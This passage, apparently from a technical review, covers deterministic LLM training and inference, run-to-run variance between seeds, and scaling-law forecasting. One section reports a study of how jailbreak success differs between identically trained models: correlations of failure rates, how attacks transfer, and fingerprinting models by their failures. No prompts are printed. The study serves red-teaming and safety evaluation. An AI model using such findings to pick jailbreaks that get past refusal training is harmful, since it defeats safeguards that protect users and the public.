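Their alternative is to switch to FP16, an older 16-bit format with 10 mantissa bits instead of 7, so its numbers are eight times closer together. It gives 258 for 256 + 1 + 1 in either order and first fails in this way at 2,048. But its range is much smaller, with a maximum of about 66,000 against 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bfloat16, and very small gradients can round to zero. The standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number before changing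 the weights.

Qi and colleagues report steadier training and higher rewards with FP16 across several algorithms and model families, and in two software frameworks. Greater precision didn't by itself make a finished model better at mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.9% on AIME 2024 in bfloat16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in a 32-bit format. This supports their explanation that FP16 helps by bringing the two programs into closer agreement. They go a little far in calling precision the root cause, since the programs disagree because they compute in different ways, and precision determines by how much. FP16 makes the disagreement much smaller but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

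Zhang and colleagues removed it completely by making both programs produce the same bits. With this method, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics reached 73% accuracy, compared with 60% using ordinary bfloat16 software and 68% using kernels that remove only the effect of batch size. One small model on one dataset is weak evidence for the size of the gain, and the results don't show whether FP16 would have done as well.

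Rounding may also discard updates when the training program sends its new weights to the inference engine. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and the arithmetic makes it plausible. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. If the training program keeps a more precise copy of a weight and changes it by 0.000001 per step, the rounded copy won't change until after about 61 steps in the same direction, and the engine will generate answers with the old weight until then.

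### How engineers fix the order

An ordinary training run can be reproduced if the same program on the same machines always adds numbers in the same order. In attention's backward pass, the simplest way to fix the order is to make the cores take turns, which leaves some of them waiting. To reduce the waiting, Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that cores ready at the same moment usually add to different totals. Most other training operations can be made deterministic with little slowdown, because the batches are large and the kernels rarely need to split a sum.

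A company serving a model to the public has a harder problem, because other people's requests change the batch. Thinking Machines Lab solved it with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each item's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three operations needed them: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, relays the result. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable token, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers without the new kernels and one with them.

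LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used inference engine, adopted these kernels. They also derived the random numbers used in sampling from a seed, so a model can repeat the same answer even at a higher temperature. With deterministic settings in the training program as well, two reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. Comparing the final weights would give slightly stronger evidence that the runs matched.

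Batch-invariant kernels don't stop the number of GPUs from affecting a model's output. Zhang and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model in 12 configurations, using one, two, four and eight GPUs with three batch sizes each. On AIME questions, the ordinary software gave an average of 12 different answers per question, so no two configurations agreed. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to 7.87. That is close to the maximum of eight implied by their other observations, which were one answer for all batch sizes with one GPU, another with two, and up to three each with four and eight.

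Their solution uses the same tree of additions for every sum. If a sum has four pieces, the software always computes (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). The grouping stays the same whether one GPU does all the additions, two GPUs compute one bracket each, or four GPUs hold one piece each. With this tree, all 12 configurations gave the same answer.

The largest system described so far is in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The company built its kernels so that pretraining, post-training and inference would agree bit for bit. It replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and mostly stopped splitting sums at small batch sizes. It uses two attention kernels, one for when the GPU has plenty of work and one for when it doesn't, and both add in the same order. In the backward pass, each group of cores writes to its own area of memory, and a later step adds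 the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek also fixes the order in which tokens arrive at each expert.

DeepSeek made training deterministic mainly to help with debugging. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the run exactly and look for the cause. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a model's size alone doesn't prevent deterministic training.

### What determinism costs

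Published estimates of how much speed a system loses by running deterministically range from over half to almost nothing, partly because they measure different things. The most quoted figure, the 61.5% slowdown that LMSYS gives for the Thinking Machines Lab version, is easy to misread because it measures added time rather than lost throughput (the amount of work done per second). The timings behind it appear in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a blog post about the work. The test took 26 seconds in normal mode, 55 seconds in the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Since 42/26 = 1.615, the improved deterministic version took 61.5% more time, and its throughput fell by 38%.

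| Source | What the figure measures | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| mbgsec, first version | time to generate answers | +112% |
| mbgsec, improved version | the same | +62% |
| LMSYS | time for 256 requests, average of six tests | +34% |
| Zhang and colleagues | time to generate answers on four GPUs | +22% to +63% |
| Gond and colleagues | tokens per second for 11 requests at once | −56% |
| Qiang and colleagues | throughput of attention's backward pass | up to −37.9% |
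| *DeepSeek-V4* | training and inference | "minimal", with no overall figure |

The 56% comes from a case in which only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer. SGLang generated 931 tokens per second when none of them required determinism, but only about 415 when one did, because all 11 then had to use the slower kernels. Gond and colleagues propose generating tokens in the normal way and then rechecking them in blocks of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never had to be rolled back, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. The example favors their design, since a service where every request needed determinism would gain less from it.

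Slowdowns for a single kernel vary just as much. Gond and colleagues found Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication kernel 63% slower than cuBLAS, while Yang and colleagues cite a performance loss of about 20% for the same approach. Different GPUs and matrix sizes may explain the gap.

Only the last two rows of the table concern training, and the 37.9% drop in throughput applies only to attention's backward pass. If that pass took a fifth of the total time, the whole run would take about 12% longer. With the better schedule in *DASH*, a complete transformer layer ran about 5% faster on average than with the older deterministic method. DeepSeek's "minimal" is therefore believable for training, although nobody can check it without an overall figure. It also leaves out the engineers' time, and a smaller group might spend more on writing its own kernels than on a slower run.

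### Other machines, later software and missing data

A deterministic program repeats its results only on the same kind of machine with the same software. Thinking Machines Lab warns that another GPU or another version of the PyTorch library may return different values. Yang and colleagues note that PyTorch's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. A driver update can also change the results, because the driver sometimes does the last stage of compiling a kernel. Anyone who wants to repeat a 2026 run exactly in 2030 may need the old software, driver and GPUs.

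The same recipe and seed can give different weights partly because the recipe doesn't document the order in which numbers are added. Yang and colleagues worked out from the outside how cuBLAS orders its additions, recorded the order as a short list of settings, and built kernels that matched cuBLAS bit for bit on two generations of NVIDIA hardware, apart from a bug they found in cuBLAS. A developer could therefore publish the order of addition along with the hyperparameters, at least for matrix multiplication. But a training run contains many other operations, and this work doesn't cover every manufacturer's chips.

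Making training deterministic doesn't make it less sensitive to small changes in the data. If a company has to delete one document from its training data for legal reasons, an otherwise exact rerun will start to diverge from the original at the first batch that the deletion changes. Someone without access to the data can't begin the rerun.

### Reproducible builds

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (June 2026), Hatta proposed that AI developers adopt reproducible builds, a practice from ordinary software. A build turns source code into a finished program, and it is reproducible if anyone who uses the same declared source and tools gets an identical file. Debian and other free operating systems have worked towards this for over a decade. Reproducible builds protect users from a compromised build server, because outsiders can rebuild a program and compare it with the official download.

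For a trained model, the declared inputs would include the training code, the data, the hyperparameters, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. Hatta argues that no existing definition of open AI requires all of these. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition requires the code and weights, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The Linux Foundation's strictest category also requires the raw data, intermediate checkpoints and logs, yet someone could retrain the model with all of these and still get different weights.

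The proposal sets out seven requirements, including one for AI systems that rewrite their own training code. Hatta cites a study by Chen and colleagues as evidence that exact rebuilding is feasible. They reproduced six open-source deep learning models and one commercial model exactly by recording random choices and replacing nondeterministic operations.

The data are probably the biggest obstacle. Many training sets contain personal information or copyrighted text that a developer can't legally pass on, which is why the Open Source Initiative accepted a description of the data instead. Requiring the data itself would exclude most large models, but without it the proposal would lose the exact match that makes it useful. Cost is another obstacle. A volunteer can rebuild many software packages on an ordinary computer, but DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, and very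 few organisations could repeat that to check the weights.

Hatta argues convincingly that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading its weights, and that checking how it was made is therefore valuable. An exact rebuild would be very strong evidence that a developer's declared inputs produced the published weights, but it wouldn't show that the inputs were good. If someone had planted harmful examples in the data, every exact rebuild would reproduce their effects, and an auditor would still have to find the problem in the data or in the model's behaviour.

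## How much behaviour differs between runs of one recipe

Few developers can repeat a large training run bit for bit, so a second run of the same recipe normally ends with different weights. Users and auditors care about this only if the second model also behaves differently. Run-to-run variance, or how much a measured quantity differs between such runs, can be tiny for one quantity and very large for another.

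### The loss barely moves

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much the final loss varied between runs of one recipe, for a language model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens of web text. The standard deviation was 0.0082 over five runs with new seeds for both the initial weights and the data order, 0.0076 over five runs that changed only the initial weights, and 0.0072 over five that changed only the data order.

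A rise of 0.0082 in the loss means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.8% lower on average, such as 0.0992 instead of 0.1. By comparison, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by nearly 0.09 on the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, roughly ten times the standard deviation.

If the two sources of randomness acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, at 0.0082, which fits Summers and Dinneen's conclusion that any small disturbance can cause most of the variation. However, five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so the three underlying standard deviations could easily be the same.

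Models with the same loss can still make different predictions. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of five separately trained 300-million-parameter models, mean accuracy on three question-answering tests rose from 58.5% for one model to 63.0% for the five together. Averaging would have changed nothing if the models had all agreed, so they must have made different mistakes.

### Lucky seeds and finite tests

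Test accuracy varies more visibly than loss. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Someone who reported only the best run could claim more than 95% accuracy and appear to have cut errors by a tenth.

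Jordan split the test images into two halves to check whether the highest-scoring runs were really better. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so almost all of their advantage came from which images happened to be in the test.

The explanation treats each image as a biased coin. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a mistake on one image makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the variance of the error rate on n images is

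Var = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If mistakes on different images are independent, image i adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the number of mistakes, where pᵢ is the probability that a run gets it wrong. Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing. The error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of images, n, so its variance is smaller by a factor of n². If n is 10,000 and p(1 − p) averages 0.02, the variance of the error rate is 0.02/10,000 = 0.000002, and its standard deviation is 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points.

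The formula gives 0.145 points when it uses the real error rate for each image, and Jordan observed 0.149. The independence assumption also holds up for individual images. In one pair of images, 36.2% of runs classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If these results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did.

The variance that the formula does not explain gives an estimate of how much the runs really differ in quality, which is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 points. On an unlimited supply of similar photographs, nearly all the runs would have almost the same accuracy.

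Two runs would still get different images right. The probability that exactly one of them gets image i right is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages 0.02, as above, this would happen on about 4% of images, or 400 of the 10,000, while the runs' total scores would typically differ by only about 20 images.

Jordan's result depends on training being long enough and stable. The table compares the spread on the test set with the estimated real spread, in percentage points. Jordan fine-tuned each of two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases.

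| Training | Standard deviation on the test | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes over the data | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Smaller BERT, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Larger BERT, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Keeping the best of several runs would therefore be pointless for the fully trained image classifier but worthwhile for the larger BERT.

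Runs also vary more in accuracy on data unlike their training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and estimated that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.03 percentage points on the standard validation images, but 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. With a standard deviation of 0.26 points, a group of 50 runs will typically contain two whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point. The cause of the larger variation on sketches is unknown.

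### Equal scores from different rules

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a much larger effect from unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

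The researchers then used sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would give 50% accuracy on examples like this, with subject and object swapped, but actual accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

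The size of the test can't explain this spread. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, p(1 − p), is never more than 0.25, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only on a test with eight or fewer examples, and McCoy and colleagues used far more. But no model got more than 4% of the examples with passive sentences right, so the recipe determined that failure quite reliably, even though it did not determine how a model would handle the subject-object swap.

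McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different solutions with about the same loss, and that the seed more or less determines which one a run reaches. A model that relies on the shortcut does well on ordinary sentences, so training does little to make it learn word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later support for this explanation. Juneja and colleagues grouped the same 100 models by whether one can move from one model's weights to another's without crossing a region of high loss. This produced almost the same two groups as sorting by scores on the difficult sentences.

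*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the problem, calling a recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the usual source but behave differently elsewhere. This is different from the incomplete descriptions that papers often contain, because a recipe can be underspecified even when its author has published every hyperparameter, the data and the code. The remedy is to change the recipe, and McCoy and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of sentences or using an architecture with stronger built-in preferences.

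### Language models trained from scratch

All 100 of those models started from the same pretrained weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied pretraining itself and released language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two of the ten largest models. Their loss jumped suddenly during training, and both ended with lower scores than the rest.

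A developer could not have identified these two runs from the recipe, because the other eight used the same one. Weight statistics began to look unusual well before the scores fell. But van der Wal and colleagues needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict the final scores reliably, which is too late to save much computing time.

They also checked whether models of the same size chose the same answers, using Cohen's kappa:

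κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. For four-option questions with 25% chance agreement, a kappa of 0.5 means that the two models pick the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small guess at many questions, so more capable ones would probably agree more often.

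### Abilities that only some runs acquire

A standard deviation is a poor summary when runs fall into two separate groups. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained on addition and then tested on longer numbers than those in the training data. At many model sizes, some seeds produce models that do well on the longer numbers and others produce models that do badly, with few in between. A researcher who trains one model per size might therefore see either sudden or smooth improvement as size increases, depending on the seed.

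*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same kind of split in language models. It cites earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, with larger models more likely to succeed. Its own experiments use ten seeds at each of the same five sizes as *PolyPythias*. They link an ability's sudden appearance to the moment the model learns the attention patterns the task requires. An average over several benchmarks can stay fairly steady while this happens, because a single ability may affect only a small part of the average.

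If 30% of runs learn a task and score 90%, while the others score 10%, the average score is 34%, which no run gets. A developer who trains three models would have about a one in three chance that none of them learns the task (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

Differences between runs matter most when the ability in question is dangerous. If k independent runs all lack the ability, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs that would have it is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), which is 63% after three runs and still 26% after ten.

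### Mistaking a seed for an improvement

Researchers who train each version once can easily mistake a lucky seed for a better recipe. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several language models to reason in Greek and found almost no improvement in accuracy. They blamed their training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they retrained one version with three seeds, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

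The weak run did much worse on logic questions and left out the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. But all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so the recipe reliably produced the behaviour it was designed to teach. The researchers had been judging the recipe by accuracy, which depended on the seed.

With a standard deviation σ between runs, a comparison needs about

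n = 2 × (3.24σ/Δ)²

runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% level. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put σ at 4.4 points, so they would have needed 11 runs of each version to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Their σ comes from only three runs, so these numbers are rough, but they could not afford even the smaller experiment.

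The usual error bars don't cover differences between training runs. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (Hoque and Hossain, 2026) describes a competition system that picks the true statement about an image from three options. With the original seed, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds for each size, the average error rate was 4.0% for the smaller set and 4.1% for the larger.

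Part of the original improvement, from 2,000 to 2,348 examples, had even passed a standard significance test, which recalculates the difference between two models on many random selections of the questions. The test can show that one finished model is better than another, but not that its recipe is better, because it doesn't account for how much models vary between runs of the same recipe.

Single runs are still common in pretraining research because of the cost. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, studied models with up to 7 billion parameters that were trained on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before ordinary text. They trained each version once, apart from two versions at 3 billion parameters, which they repeated with three seeds. To judge whether a gain was stable, they compared it with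 how much it varied between checkpoints in the second half of training. This filters out short-lived fluctuations, but it misses chance effects that last the whole run, because they affect every checkpoint.

The stronger evidence comes from repeating the comparison in different settings. The bracket exercise beat the same amount of practice on ordinary text in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and training data. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur only about 2% of the time. When researchers can't run many seeds, spreading their runs over several settings seems sensible if they care about the general effect and not the exact gain in one setting.

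### Which requests a model fails to refuse

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. Testers usually examine one finished model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a second run of the same recipe would fail on the same prompts.

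Chang and colleagues took 75 pretrained models with 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a collection made for forecasting experiments. The models cover 25 data recipes, which differ in their sources, filtering and mixing, with three pretraining seeds for each. The researchers gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Each of these answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave each model a failure rate for every prompt, and the researchers correlated these rates between pairs of models.

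Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate. If the true rate for a prompt is 50%, the measured one has a standard deviation of 11 points, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this by first measuring how well each model agrees with itself. They computed the failure rates separately from its odd-numbered and even-numbered answers and correlated the two lists. If this correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 answers is

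ρ = 2h/(1 + h)

and the corrected correlation between models a and b, whose measured correlation is r, is

r / √(ρₐρ_b)

For example, if h were 0.90 for both models, each would have a reliability of 0.947, and a measured correlation of 0.93 would become 0.98. The correction removes only random error from sampling, so if the judge makes the same mistake about both models, it stays in the result.

| What the two models have in common | Corrected correlation |
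|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with separate safety training | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Different data recipes and pretraining runs | 0.779 |

The squared correlation between two models' rates is the share of one model's variation across prompts that the other model's rates can account for. This share is 97% for two copies of one pretraining run, 66% for two runs of one data recipe and 61% for models with different data recipes. The order was the same for all 25 data recipes.

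The 0.844 comes from repeating one of the pretraining runs twice with its original seed. Rounding made the new runs diverge from the original and from each other, and the resulting models agreed only slightly more than models from different seeds. Sharing only the initial weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference. Publishing the seed therefore gives outsiders almost no help in predicting which prompts will work if the training software is nondeterministic. The researchers repeated only one run, so the exact size of the small increase in agreement from reusing a seed is uncertain.

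Even the lowest correlation in the table is fairly high, partly because almost every model refuses certain prompts and almost no model refuses certain others. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts that pair a set of requests with a set of wordings. When they subtracted the average effect of each request and each wording, the gap in correlation between copies of one run and separate runs of one data recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

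The judge often wrongly labels refusals as compliance. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which the researchers lowered to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. Copies of one run tend to give nearly identical answers, so the judge might repeat its errors on them and make the copies look too similar. To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. Copies of one run still agreed more than separate runs, by 0.156 in uncorrected correlation (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge therefore probably didn't create the effect, but it may have exaggerated it.

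The data recipe had much more influence on how often a model failed overall than on the correlations in the table. It explained 49% of the variance in average failure rates (with a wide interval, from 12% to 70%), compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the post-training seed. These results can both be true because a correlation ignores the overall level. If one model's failure rate were exactly 10 points higher than another's on every prompt, their correlation would be 1.

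All of this evidence comes from models in one family, with at most 1 billion parameters and similar post-training. For the data recipe that the researchers tested at all three sizes, the gap between copies and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These figures show no clear trend to extend to larger models. Using a different set of safety examples barely changed the gap. Commercial chatbots are far larger and go through more extensive safety training, which could make their refusals more consistent. Testing this would take a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite a group that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, each of which took about 15,000 hours of processor time.

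### What one model can show about its recipe

Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of two data recipes to find out which recipe produces safer models. Chang and colleagues simulated this by picking one of their six models for each recipe and comparing the resulting ranking with the ranking from the six-model averages. The single models gave the opposite ranking in 23.4% of comparisons. Guessing would do so half the time, so one model gives some information about its recipe, but not enough to settle a close comparison.

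A simple calculation gives almost the same rate. A single model's failure rate has a standard error of 3.44 points as an estimate of its recipe's average, and the averages themselves have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If both follow a bell curve, the expected share of reversed comparisons is

(1/π) × arctan(3.44/3.5) ≈ 25%

With three pretraining runs per recipe, the standard error falls to 1.99 points, but the formula still gives a 16% chance of ranking the recipes wrongly. Two single models would have to differ by about 9.5 points to exceed the usual 95% margin for comparing recipes, and averages of three runs by about 5.5.

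Results from one model are much weaker evidence of how other models will respond to particular prompts. When a prompt made one model fail at least nine times in ten, it did the same to 75.0% of copies from the same pretraining run, 60.9% of models from other runs of the same data recipe and 58.7% of models with other data recipes. A jailbreak found on one of these models is therefore hardly more likely to work on a retrained version than on a model of the same size with different data. The most effective type of attack was the same in only 27% of pairs of models from different runs of one data recipe, compared with 67% of pairs of copies.

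The same variation could help an auditor identify a model. Chang and colleagues matched each model to the one with the most similar failure rates, and in all 75 cases they found the other copy of its pretraining run. Fifty randomly chosen prompts were enough 98% of the time. They identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. They tested only copies with the same kind of safety training, so a developer might make a model unrecognisable by fine-tuning it differently.

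A single model is enough to prove that a recipe *can* produce some behaviour, such as failing to refuse a certain request. Showing that it usually or never does requires training several models. An auditor checking one deployed model doesn't need other runs, since that model is the one people will use. But the results apply only to those weights, so if the company repeats the pretraining, even with the same data and seed, the auditor should repeat the tests.

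## Predicting behaviour from the recipe

Variation between seeds limits how precisely anyone can predict a model from its recipe, but a developer still needs some forecast before paying for a large training run. Researchers can predict the model's loss well, and they can usually tell which of two data recipes will score higher on a benchmark. Forecasts of individual benchmark scores fail more often, and some findings about a model's conduct, such as whether it gives harmful advice, surprised the people who trained it.

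### Loss from size and data

A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink.

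Hoffmann and colleagues also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants printed in their paper, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.94

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce these constants and couldn't. They didn't have the original measurements, so they took a scatter plot from the paper's PDF and converted the position and colour of each dot back into a model size, a training cost and a loss. This gave them 245 runs, of which they set aside five outliers. Their own fit gives

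L = 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 + 2,085.43/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 1.97

| Constants | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as printed | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| 2024 refit | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The three predictions are close, but they lead to different advice. Doubling Chinchilla's training text would lower the loss by 0.029 according to the printed constants and by 0.017 according to the refit. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and for a fixed amount of compute the loss is lowest when α times the size term equals β times the data term. In the refit these products are 0.0283 and 0.0275, so Chinchilla is close to the optimum. With the printed constants they are 0.0284 and 0.0457, so a developer relying on them would train a smaller model on more text. Besiroglu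 and colleagues calculate that the 2022 fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the 2022 paper's two other methods also supported about 20.

Two mistakes explain the bad fit. The paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value in comments in the paper's source file. The fitting program also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it found the best constants, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The early stop also produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for one quantity. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

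In the refit, the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half of B itself, so the individual constants are much less reliable than the total. Errors also grow outside the range of the fitted runs. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in a large set of runs, but its error was about three times as large on the most distant extrapolations as between the fitted points.

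A scaling law also doesn't quite predict behaviour from a description alone, because its constants depend on the data and the architecture. A developer who changes either has to train a series of small models and fit the formula again. Someone who has only read the recipe can't do this without the data.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Most people care about what a model can do more than about its loss. A common way to forecast a benchmark score is to predict the loss from the amount of computing C and then the accuracy from the loss:

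L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The second formula gives an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs as the loss falls past L₀, and then levels off.

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss can cause a large error in the predicted score. Suppose the score on a four-option test starts at 25% and can reach 100%, and the middle four-fifths of that rise occurs while the loss falls by 0.22. The printed Chinchilla constants and the refit predict losses that differ by 0.037. Near L₀, where the curve is steepest, that difference would change the predicted score by about 14 points.

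The S-curve also has to match how task performance changes with loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On some of the others, performance got worse as the loss fell, or improved and then got worse. On the rest, it jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

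Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two training sets, C4 and RedPajama, shows how easily such a forecast can go wrong. Comparing losses between models trained on different data requires a common set of held-out text. The researchers changed only this text, keeping the same models and test scores. With general web text, the two training sets gave the same relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With computer code, C4 seemed much better. On another test, switching the held-out text reversed which training set looked better.

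The 39% figure describes one study's tasks and models, and some of the failures may have simple causes. For example, scores on a test called BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one set of models, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may fix some of these problems.

Loss seems to be a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same loss had about the same abilities if they shared pretraining data, despite differences in size, hyperparameters, architecture and even tokeniser. This fits the trouble with C4 and RedPajama, but it can't be a strict rule. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that models with almost identical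 loss can differ substantially on other tasks. Even if equal losses always meant equal scores, scores could still jump at a loss that no small model has reached.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to deal with irregular curves by training a neural network to continue a model's record of scores, using its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-curve. Part of this improvement comes from having more information, because the method needs scores from checkpoints of a run already under way. It would help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast results from the recipe alone.

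*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts performance on benchmarks so hard that every small model scores close to zero. Those scores don't show when an ability will appear, so the researchers add hints to the questions until small models can answer some of them. They then fit a single law to model scale and the amount of help, and set the help to zero to forecast performance on the original benchmark. They suggest that safety teams could use this method to anticipate the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear. The method assumes that needing a hint is similar enough to needing a larger model for one to stand in for the other, which may not hold for every ability.

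All these methods deal mainly with pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially change a model's benchmark scores without changing the pretraining compute. Two chatbots built on the same pretrained model could therefore score quite differently, even though the scaling law would give both the same forecast.

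### Which recipe will do better

A developer choosing between recipes needs only the order of their scores, not the exact values. Size and the number of tokens are just two parts of a recipe, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) examines how other design decisions affect performance. One of those decisions is the choice of data, and the most thorough experiment on it is *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025). They trained 1,050 language models, covering 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Each fully trained model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. Chang and colleagues later used these models to study jailbreaks.

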